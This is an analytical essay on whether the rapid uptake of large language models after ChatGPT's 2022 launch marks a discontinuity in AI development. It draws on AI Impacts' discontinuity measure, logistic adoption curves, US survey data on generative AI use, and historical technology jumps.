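# Does the rapid spread of large language models mark a discontinuity in AI's development?

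## What spread after 2022, and what would count as a discontinuity

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They usually then train it further to follow instructions. For several years these models were tools for specialists. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could type to a large language model and get an answer, and within a few years these models were in mass use. Some writers call this a break in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and compare it to the bursts of diversification in the history of life. Others think that people are mistaking fast adoption for a change in the technology. People could have adopted the technology suddenly without the technology itself changing course, so the dispute involves two separate questions.

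### From translation to chat, 2017 to 2022

Today's models descend from a translation system. In the mid-2010s the standard network for language was recurrent, meaning that it processed a sentence one word at a time and needed the result for each word before starting the next. Engineers therefore could not split the work on one sentence among many processors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their design, the transformer, relies on attention, a calculation that compares every position in a text with every other and weights each by its relevance. These comparisons can all run at once. Attention was not new, but earlier systems had nearly always combined it with a recurrent network. The larger of the team's two main models had 213 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and trained for three and a half days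 on eight graphics chips. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation, with a fraction of the usual training computation. The team introduced a new method, which they tested on translation and sentence parsing.

Because a transformer trains in parallel, developers could make it much bigger. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list later models growing from 100 million parameters to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion. They describe their approach as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training.

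GPT-3 was surprising because a user could give it a new task by putting an instruction, and perhaps a few worked examples, into the prompt, the text that the model continues. Earlier models needed thousands of examples and a further round of training for each new task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% from an instruction alone and 71.2% with a few examples, as good as models that researchers had trained specifically for the test and that also had no documents to consult. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), this behaviour was "mostly absent" in GPT-2, the predecessor with 1.5 billion parameters.

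The same team also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and on most tasks the scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, so this may be less of a break than it sounds. In the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant said the growth of ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Nearly two years before ChatGPT, then, at least some specialists saw a steady trend and expected it to continue.

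GPT-3 was still awkward to use. It had learned to continue text from the internet, which is a different job from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, worked on that gap in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
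3. The team adjusted GPT-3 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model.

Each step used only about 13,000 to 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. These contractors worked for OpenAI, but a separate group that had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The architecture was the same throughout, so this large gain in usefulness did not come from scale.

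ChatGPT applied the same methods to conversation. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a "sibling model to InstructGPT", with dialogues added to the training data, and said that the underlying model, one of its GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year. The chat format, which let users ask follow-up questions, was new to the public, and so was the free access. According to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, some OpenAI employees thought that a chatbot on a two-year-old model might seem boring (the "two years" fits GPT-3 better than GPT-3.5), and annoyed rivals pointed out that the underlying technology was not strictly new. Google had introduced PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3, in April 2022. A chat window did not guarantee success either, since BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had released months before ChatGPT, flopped.

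The technical steps in this history therefore fall in 2017, 2020 and early 2022, and the rush of users comes after all of them.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

Models' capabilities, the number of people using them and the effects of that use may all change at different speeds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) on a distinction between invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use the methods) and adoption (the decision to use a product). Each, they argue, has its own timescale. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an AI code editor as an example of innovation and individuals building simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption. Adaptation follows adoption, as people and institutions rearrange what they do around the technology. In this scheme, ChatGPT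 was an innovation that set off a wave of adoption.

"Sudden" is ambiguous too. It can mean a jump in level, where some measured quantity leaps far above its trend and may then go on at the old pace. It can mean a lasting acceleration, where the slope is steeper from some date on but no single reading is startling. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, stresses this distinction between discontinuous progress and progress that is merely fast. "Sudden" can also mean a change of kind, where the new thing does something the old thing did not do at all. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a prompt is the obvious candidate, but it is hard to classify, because it looks like a new ability when GPT-3 is compared with GPT-2 and like a rising curve when the whole series of model sizes is considered.

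For jumps there is a yardstick. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, went looking for jumps in the history of technology, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect. The group measures its size in years. If a quantity y was growing at a steady rate g, and a new record arrives, the size of the jump is

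D = (y_new − y_last) / g − (t_new − t_last)

or, in words, the years of earlier progress that the new record is worth, minus the years that actually went by. (If the earlier growth was exponential, logarithms of y take the place of y.) The example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units are worth 100 years of progress, five of which had passed, so the jump is 95 years.

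AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, which puts the example just short of large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure. Catching up to the old trend does not count, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once is a jump of zero. After a single surprising point the group keeps the old trend, but after two in a row it starts a new, faster one, which is how it records an acceleration. The ten-year mark is a threshold for reporting, not part of the definition, since AI Impacts also applies the word "discontinuity" to a jump of a little over five years in computer chess, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board).

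GPT-3 looks most like a discontinuity in model size, but its jump was worth less than a year of progress at the earlier pace, far short of a moderate discontinuity. The largest models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in 2020, a factor of 170 in about two years. At that pace, a tenfold increase like GPT-3's takes eleven months. However, ten years of progress at that pace would multiply model size by more than a hundred billion. When a trend is already this steep, almost no physically possible jump would pass the test, so "no discontinuity" is compatible with very rapid change. The size of a jump in years is therefore more informative than whether it is labelled a discontinuity.

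The choice of quantity matters as much. AI Impacts lists several possible measures for the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, including the cotton a gin can clean per minute in ideal conditions, the cotton a worker actually cleans in a day, the number of gins in use and the value of cotton. A new gin could sharply increase one of these and leave another unchanged. Likewise, a chatbot launch could cause a jump in users without a jump in capability. ChatGPT's own user count cannot have a discontinuity in this sense, because it began at zero and had no earlier trend to depart from.

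### Why ordinary uptake can look abrupt

Uptake has a typical shape of its own, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the supply of new users runs out. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here N(t) is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling that the number approaches, r sets the pace, and t0 is the midpoint, when half of the eventual users have joined. To find when uptake reaches a given share f of the ceiling, rearrange the formula:

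t − t0 = ln(f / (1 − f)) / r

If r is 1 per year, the curve takes about 4.6 years (ln 99) to climb from 1% of its ceiling to the midpoint at 50%. It takes about 4.4 years to climb from 10% to 90%, with 2.2 years on each side of the midpoint.

| Years from midpoint | Share of ceiling | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.1 points |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
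| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| +1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| +2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |

People living through the spread of a technology may see it as a curiosity in the third year before the midpoint and an upheaval in the midpoint year, even though the curve's ceiling (K), growth rate (r) and midpoint (t0) haven't changed. Proportional growth slows over that period. A technology at 1% of its ceiling multiplies its users by nearly 2.7 in the next year, while one at 50% multiplies them by less than 1.5.

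A careless analyst could find a discontinuity even in this smooth curve. Suppose the only readings are from four and three years before the midpoint and from the midpoint itself. The first two show a gain of 2.9 points a year. If the analyst treats that as a linear trend, the next 45 points equal about 15 years of progress. They took only three years, so AI Impacts' formula gives a moderate jump of 12 years. If the analyst instead assumes that early growth is exponential, as AI Impacts tends to do in ambiguous cases, uptake reaches the last reading about half a year later than predicted. A claim of a break in uptake therefore depends heavily on the curve assumed beforehand. A genuine break would be a change in r or K, and K is especially hard to estimate from early figures because the first part of the curve looks much the same whether the ceiling is high or low.

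### Who sees what

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, are among those who see breaks. They borrow from evolutionary biology the idea that short upheavals interrupt long calm periods, and divide the history of AI since 1943 into five eras. The transformer opens the latest era, and ChatGPT opens only a subdivision of it, labelled mass consumer adoption. Their formal test declares a break when the entropy of the distribution of systems in use, a measure of how evenly use is spread among them, rises faster than some critical rate. But they give no value for that rate and leave fitting the test to data for later. As the test is written, a single product that drew most users to itself would lower the entropy and so would not register as a break. And because the test measures which systems people use, a positive result would not show that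 capability had jumped. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) looks at the technology itself and finds bursts of newly named designs, which it likens to adaptive radiation, the rapid branching of one lineage into many forms. The bursts peak in 2017 and 2021, both before ChatGPT.

The evidence for an acceleration is more definite. Baciak and colleagues cite work by Ho and colleagues on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024, and by about 15 a year after that. Baciak and colleagues count this as support for their upheavals, but the score began rising faster rather than jumping. Each year at the new rate puts it about 7 points further above the old trend, a little less than a year of progress at the old rate.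 The acceleration also began about seventeen months after ChatGPT's launch, so the two are separate events, though the launch may have contributed to the acceleration.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They think its effects could be very large but expect them to take decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly. AI Impacts was also unconvinced by arguments for a large jump in AI progress, though it called the question open and noted that many thinkers disagreed.

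*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of their timetable but rejects their conclusion. It grants that effects may arrive gradually at first and that people could have predicted something like this technology, but argues that "something being predictable does not make it continuous." A slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. This reasoning is sound, so neither a smooth capability curve nor a slow economic response would refute the claim of a change of kind. But the claim then rests on no measured quantity, so its defenders have to name something AI does or changes that has no precedent in earlier technologies.

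## Surveys and usage records: how fast people took it up

Surveys can largely show whether people took up large language models suddenly, at least in the United States, where researchers have asked most often. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, designed a survey to compare the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer (PC) and the internet. "Generative AI" also includes programs that make images, audio or video, but respondents named ChatGPT most often.

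### A survey built for comparison

The three economists used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. It copies the questions and timing of the Current Population Survey, the government survey behind the monthly unemployment rate. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, recruits the respondents from a panel of about 15 million people. The panel is not a random sample, so the team set targets for age, sex, education, income and other traits, and weighted the answers to make the sample match the government's. After a pilot in June 2024, they collected 5,014 responses in August and 5,329 in November, and they report the two rounds together.

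In October 1984 the government survey began to include a question on whether workers used a computer for their job, and in 2001 it added one about the internet. Bick and colleagues used the same wording to ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the aim was to compare the speed of adoption directly. They also asked a similar question about use outside work. Before either question, respondents read a short definition with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and those who said they had never heard of generative AI skipped the rest.

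In the February 2025 version, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI at work or elsewhere. Among workers, 26.5% used it for their job, 22.9% had done so in the previous week and 9.0% every workday. The team checked these results by asking the same questions in a different online survey in December 2024, which gave 40.7% overall and 27.1% for work. They also compared them with a survey by the Pew Research Center, which recruits people by post and includes some without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, and the economists found 29% half a year later.

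The final figures are higher because first asking people whether they had heard of generative AI turned out to lower the count of users. Bick and colleagues tested this in August 2025 by asking a random part of the sample the questions in the old order, and 79.6% said they had heard of it. They asked the others directly whether they used it, offering "had not heard of it" only as a reason for not using it, and awareness came out at 88.4%. Some people may have said no to the first question because they guessed it would let them skip others. The team then reweighted the 2024 answers to correct for this, which raised reported use by 5 to 6 points. The correction assumes that the bias was as large in 2024 as in 2025, which is plausible because awareness under the old order had hardly changed.

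In the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, therefore, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. Among workers, 27% had used it for their job in the past week, 10% on every workday and 17% on some. (The working paper also has a 27%, but there it is the rounded share of workers who used it for their job at all.)

### "As fast as" or "faster than" the PC

To compare technologies of different ages, the team counted years from the first mass-market product of each. For the PC, they chose the IBM PC, released in August 1981. For the internet, they chose April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its network and commercial traffic took over. For generative AI, they chose ChatGPT.

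Overall use of generative AI grew much faster than use of the internet or the PC. Generative AI was at 45% after two years. The internet reached 20% in its second year and 60% in its seventh. The PC had reached 20% in its third year and took until its 22nd to reach 70%.

The comparison with the PC is closer for use at work. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. The working paper compared that with its own figure of 27% after two years and described adoption at work as ["as fast as"] the PC's. When the journal *Management Science* published the paper in 2026, the phrase was "faster than". The most likely cause of the change is the reweighting. The team's later running series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, puts use for work at 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 and 31.0% in the fourth. This raises the lead over the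 PC from about 2 points to about 7, still measured a year sooner after launch. But the October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* already had the 45% and still said "as fast as". Both versions describe the same behaviour in 2024, so the choice of phrase is weak evidence for or against a break.

Early adopters of generative AI were also much like early adopters of computers. In both 1984 and 2024, workers with a degree were about twice as likely to use the new tool as those without one, and older workers lagged. The exception was that women led in computer use, because so many secretaries used computers, while men led in generative AI. So far, generative AI seems to be spreading like earlier office technology, but with a faster start.

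### After the first two years

The same team has repeated the survey every quarter. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share of working-age adults who use generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Use for work rose to 45.2% by the same quarter.

| Quarter | Any use, ages 18–64 | Use for work, employed |
|---|---|---|
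| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

Assuming that hardly anyone used generative AI before ChatGPT's launch, use grew by about 25 percentage points a year between the launch and the first of these readings. Since then it has grown quite steadily, by about 10 points a year. Adoption either skipped the slow start of a logistic curve or passed through it within months, before anyone had organised a survey.

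Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone follow a similar pattern. According to *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Pew found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, eight months after its launch, and 23% by February 2024. The share was 34% in 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports 44% in the latest round. Pew changed the question in 2026, from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to which chatbots they use, so the rise from 34% to 44% is less certain than the earlier ones. Use grew much faster in the first eight months than at any time in the following two years.

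Not every group followed this pattern. Among the students surveyed for *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), all at one elite American college, adoption reached 80% in under two years and accelerated over that time. Of those using generative AI by autumn 2024, 19.8% had started in autumn 2023, 24.1% in spring 2024 and 31.2% in autumn 2024. The students reported these dates from memory. Uptake took several terms even on a campus where everyone writes essays, which is about as favourable a setting as a text generator could have.

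It is harder to say how far use will spread. In Pew's survey of February 2026, about half of adults did not use chatbots. Only 5% of these non-users thought it highly likely that they would start within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. If everyone in both groups did, use would rise from 49% to about 60%. People are poor judges of what they will do with a technology, so use could go higher, but these answers are some reason not to assume that it will keep growing at its early pace.

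### Why the surveys disagree

For February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults ever use a chatbot. Three months later, Edison Research, part of the research company SSRS, found that 65% had used an AI platform in the past week (SSRS, *AI Usage in America*, 2026). The second share should be smaller, since anyone who used a chatbot last week has used one at some time. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) reports a share between these two, with half of adults using AI tools weekly around the new year.

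| Survey | Date | Who | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | All adults | AI tools, past month | 64% |
| Verasight | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | All adults | AI tools, at least weekly | 50% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | All adults | Ever use AI chatbots | 49% |
| Bick and colleagues | Q1 2026 | Ages 18–64 | Use generative AI | 57.9% |
| SSRS | May 2026 | All adults | An AI platform, past week | 65% |

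Age explains one of the gaps almost completely. Pew surveys everyone over 18, and only 23% of those aged 65 or more use chatbots, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 63% of adults under 50. Weighting the two younger groups by their shares of the working-age population gives about 57% for people aged 18 to 64, within a point or so of Bick and colleagues' figure for the same quarter. The two teams used different samples and questions, so their agreement is good reason to trust both.

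Neither age nor interviewing quality can explain the difference between the Pew and SSRS results, because both surveys cover adults of all ages and SSRS also collected Pew's data. Timing explains a little of it, since Bick and colleagues' series rose by about 4 points from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Sampling error, which is about 3 points either way in a survey of around 1,000 people, could explain a little more. That leaves a gap of about ten points.

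The results probably differ because people understood the questions differently. Pew asked about chatbots, while SSRS tracks "AI platforms" by name, including Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, which their makers have built into a search engine, office software and messaging apps. Someone who has read an AI answer above the search results may well say they have used Gemini but not chatbots. This could matter a lot, since 60% of Pew's own respondents read AI summaries in search results. People may also remember more when asked about a specific week and given a list of familiar names than when asked a general question about their habits. Such effects are plausible, given that changing only the order moved the result by several points in the August 2025 experiment.

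Browsing records provide a check on the surveys that does not depend on memory. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* examined which households visited ChatGPT and found rates comparable to those in the surveys. Its records cover only websites opened on home computers, so they probably miss a good deal of use.

Some surveys find that the share of people who use AI tools at least sometimes has stopped growing. In Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America*, just under six in ten of the people who knew of AI tools said they used them "often" or "sometimes", the same as in November 2025. But the share answering "often" rose from 17% to 24%, and the share answering "never" fell from 26% to 17%. If the combined share stayed level, occasional users were becoming regular ones, while people who had never tried the tools were moving up to "rarely". Ipsos also updated its list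 of example products between the two rounds, which makes them harder to compare.

### Firms, and a jump made by a questionnaire

Businesses appear to be far behind their own workers in adopting AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, based on a survey the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. In November, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work.

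Much of this gap comes from counting firms instead of people. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ about 27% of workers. Those with 250 or more are under 1% of firms and employ 56%. The largest firms use AI most, so a survey that counts every firm equally produces a low number. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed executives in November 2025 and weighted their answers by number of employees. It found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models. These figures are a better measure of how many workers could have access to AI than of how many use it.

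The wording of the Census question also lowered the figure. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A restaurant owner who wrote job advertisements with ChatGPT could correctly have answered no. The new question asks about AI "in any of its business functions". Adoption as measured by the old question rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level of just under 10%. It was 18% by the end of December, as measured by the new question. Reported use in manufacturing rose by 159% between the two versions.

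If the two series were joined on a chart, manufacturers' reported use of AI would more than double in about three months, which would look like two years of progress. Nearly all of that jump comes from the change in the question's wording, but it would be easy to mistake for a discontinuity. The survey may still miss some AI use even with the new wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* uses European surveys, which allow the two kinds of question to be compared, to project that 34% of US firms would report using AI for any purpose. Allen suggests that firms may still think the Bureau is asking about substantial use.

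### Counting ChatGPT's users

The most repeated figure on this subject is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. It is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, not a figure from OpenAI, and Reuters reported it on 1 February 2023. The analysts used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, which suggested that ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January. From this they inferred that about 100 million people had used it at some point that month. Such estimates can count a person with a phone and a laptop twice, and they include people who tried ChatGPT only once.

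Later counts suggest that the first one may have included many people who did not become regular users. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has a table of user numbers drawn from press reports, which lists 110 million ChatGPT users in January 2024, a year after the UBS estimate. The table seems to count weekly users, while UBS counted monthly ones, so both figures can be right. If so, ChatGPT took about a year to reach as many weekly users as it had monthly users in January 2023.

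The table lists 350 million ChatGPT users in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025, and OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. ChatGPT was adding more people per month at the end of this period than at the start, but its proportional growth had slowed, from a pace that would multiply its users by about 3.5 in a year to one that would double them. Growth in the lower half of a logistic curve follows the same pattern. These figures are OpenAI's own counts, or journalists' reports of them, and no outsider has audited them.

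Only about 5% of users paid at the start of 2024, 4% in April 2025, and between 5% and 6% in February 2026, when there were roughly 50 million subscribers.

ChatGPT was probably not the fastest product to reach 100 million users. Epoch AI names two possible exceptions, the game Pokémon Go (measured by downloads) and Threads, Meta's social network attached to Instagram. Nobody regards Threads as a break in technology. It spread fast because its users already had an account, a phone and something to follow.

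### Is the comparison with earlier technologies fair?

ChatGPT had some of those advantages, which is one reason to be careful with the claim that people adopted generative AI faster than the PC or the internet. Another reason is that the comparison depends on the start date chosen for each technology.

**Launch dates.** Bick and colleagues, who chose their launch dates partly by asking ChatGPT, note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, PCs took seven years to reach 25% of workers, and generative AI spread much faster. The start date for generative AI is just as debatable. If it began with GPT-3 in 2020, late 2024 is year four rather than year two. The internet reached 20% in its second year and 60% in its seventh, which on a straight line gives 36% in its fourth, so generative AI's 45% would still be ahead in overall use. Its lead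 at work would disappear, because 32% of workers in four years is 8 points a year, about the same as the PC's 25% in three years when counted from 1981.

After 2022 people took up programs they could talk to, and it seems unreasonable to date that from the earlier use of transformers inside a search engine. A sceptic could still count all kinds of AI, which makes adoption look much more gradual. Epoch AI cites a claim by Logan Kilpatrick that Google was already running its search engine on transformers, for billions of people, before the present wave of chatbots. Pew has asked since December 2022 how often people think they interact with AI of any kind. The share answering at least several times a day was 28% that month, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and 36% in February 2026.

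Bick and colleagues think that low cost is one likely reason generative AI spread so fast. Buying a PC in 1984 was expensive, and going online in 1995 meant buying a modem and paying a monthly bill. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned, and by 2022 nearly 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access. Bick and colleagues' results allow a rough test of the role of cost. At work, where the employer paid for the computer, adoption in the original figures was 27% for generative AI and 25% for the PC. Outside work, where the household paid, it was 34% for generative AI and 5% for the PC. Few non-users now cite cost as a reason for not using generative AI; in Verasight's survey, only 3% did.

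On this view, ChatGPT's early years resemble the late phase of an older diffusion, that of computers, phones and internet connections. People had already acquired these over four decades, which was the slow and expensive part. This explains how the number of users could rise suddenly without any jump in what the technology could do, but not why people kept coming back to ChatGPT in particular when other free chatbots had failed.

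**Households and individuals.** Historical data on electricity, telephones and television mostly count households, while surveys of AI count people. Verasight's comparison of AI with television and mobile phones mixes the two. It also compares monthly use of a mostly free service with ownership of something people had to buy. Correcting for the mix of households and people would make AI's spread look faster, because a family of four with one ChatGPT user counts as a household that has AI in a household survey, but as one user among four people in a survey of individuals.

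New technologies have been spreading faster over time, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that ChatGPT spread faster than this trend predicts. Epoch AI fitted the trend to data on technology adoption by American households, going back to electricity. On the fitted line, the time a technology needed to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extended to 2022, the trend predicts 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT had 10% of the US population as weekly users in just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

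The second of those milestones is doubtful. Epoch AI estimates American users from the American share of visits to the site. It uses a share of 15.7% for daily users in early 2025, and the same share of 500 million weekly users would be about 23% of the US population. This hardly affects the conclusion, because ChatGPT would still be years ahead of the trend line. By a measure like AI Impacts', it arrived six to eight years early, which is a real departure from the trend but a little short of that group's ten-year threshold.

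The trend toward faster adoption is less certain than the comparison suggests. Epoch AI included only technologies that eventually reached 70% of households, most of them consumer electronics, and nobody knows yet whether AI belongs in that group. It also found that newer technologies spread faster only in the later stages, with no clear acceleration over the century in reaching the first 10% of households. The trend therefore doesn't explain ChatGPT's unusually fast start, and free access through existing devices remains the better explanation.

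**Any use and hours of use.** In all these figures, someone who tried a chatbot once last week counts the same as someone who works with it all day. This is the most damaging objection to the adoption figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress it in *AI as Normal Technology*. Bick and colleagues found that, among people who used generative AI for work in late 2024, 34% had used it every workday of the previous week, 52% on some days and 14% not at all. On the days they used it, about two thirds spent less than an hour on it. Across the whole workforce, people used it for 1% to 5% of working hours, or 1% to 7% in the journal version of the paper.

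That share has grown, mainly because more people use the tools. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the proportion of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over about the same period, the proportion of working hours in which workers used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Dividing the second proportion by the first gives a rough estimate for weekly users, who used it in about 15% of their working hours at the start and 16% at the end.

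AI use is also limited across job tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have an adoption rate of at least 20% among workers, but only 40% of occupations and fewer than 3% of job tasks have a rate of at least 50%.

The 1984 survey cannot show whether generative AI is used less heavily than the PC was at the same age, because it asked workers whether they used a computer, not for how long. A secretary with a word processor may have spent most of the day at it, and if many did, the PC was ahead in hours of use though level in number of users. The claim that generative AI spread faster therefore holds for the number of people who use it but is untested for how much they use it.

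## Earlier technologies: how often sudden change occurs and what causes it

Generative AI gained users faster than the PC or the internet did, but that alone does not show whether the technology itself had departed from its earlier trend. Some earlier technologies did suddenly advance well beyond their trends. Others spread quickly although engineers had changed little, and some advanced suddenly but produced something few people wanted.

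### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the output of cotton gins. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve, or 32%, contained at least one that was both large (a century or more) and robust. Ten events produced all of these large robust jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Most progress still came in smaller steps, and large robust jumps made up an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend.

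The George Washington Bridge in New York is an example of sudden change. According to Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, the record span for a suspension bridge rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. Two years later, in 1931, the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

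Nuclear weapons made a far bigger jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years. In 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress if the earlier trend was exponential, or some three million years if it was linear. However, the group found no clear jump in the cost of producing an explosion of a given size.

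The 32% is not the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the group started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have been discontinuous. It got many of them by asking on social media and offering a bounty, and some by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. About fifty suggestions remained uninvestigated or unfinished. People who look for jumps in this way will find more than a random search would, so Grace treats the 32% as something like an upper bound. (The group examined some trends over short periods only and may have missed jumps there, but this bias is probably the smaller one.)

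Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their sudden jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4, or 8%.

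Sempere got a fairer sample but gave up measurement, and he suspects that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies, which allows a small check. In a comment on the survey, one of the group's researchers wrote that Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, and that AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. Three in seven is slightly more than the third that Sempere assumed and would raise his 8% to about 10%, though seven cases are very few. The researcher also pointed out that some entries, such as robotics, are so broad that a jump somewhere inside them is likely. Sempere rechecked his data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones.

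These rates cover a technology's whole history, whereas the claim about large language models concerns a few particular years. Sempere estimates that a technology picked at random has about a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust jump. For AI, he estimates 0.6% per year, based on a 30% chance that it will have such a jump at some time and, if so, a chance of about 2% per year. He admits that he did not derive these numbers in a principled way. Even so, a large jump around 2022 would be a rare event, and a claim that one happened needs direct evidence.

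One of Sempere's reasons for the higher figure was that GPT-3 was "maybe a discontinuity for language models". Several commenters disagreed, arguing that GPT-3 had followed a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. If results improve with spending along a known curve, any jump must come from a jump in spending. One commenter calculated that a secret trillion-dollar American project would have been slightly under four years ahead of the existing trend in computing power, at a time when the largest projects cost roughly $100 million. AI Impacts also found no jump of ten years or more in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the field's main contest in 2012, though Grace herself says that two trends are not many.

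### What makes a trend jump

Several of the largest jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold that had kept its earlier improvements from affecting the record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at up to 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been some six years ahead of the ships, too small a jump for AI Impacts to report. But aeroplanes could not fly that far, so for sixteen years their gains in speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

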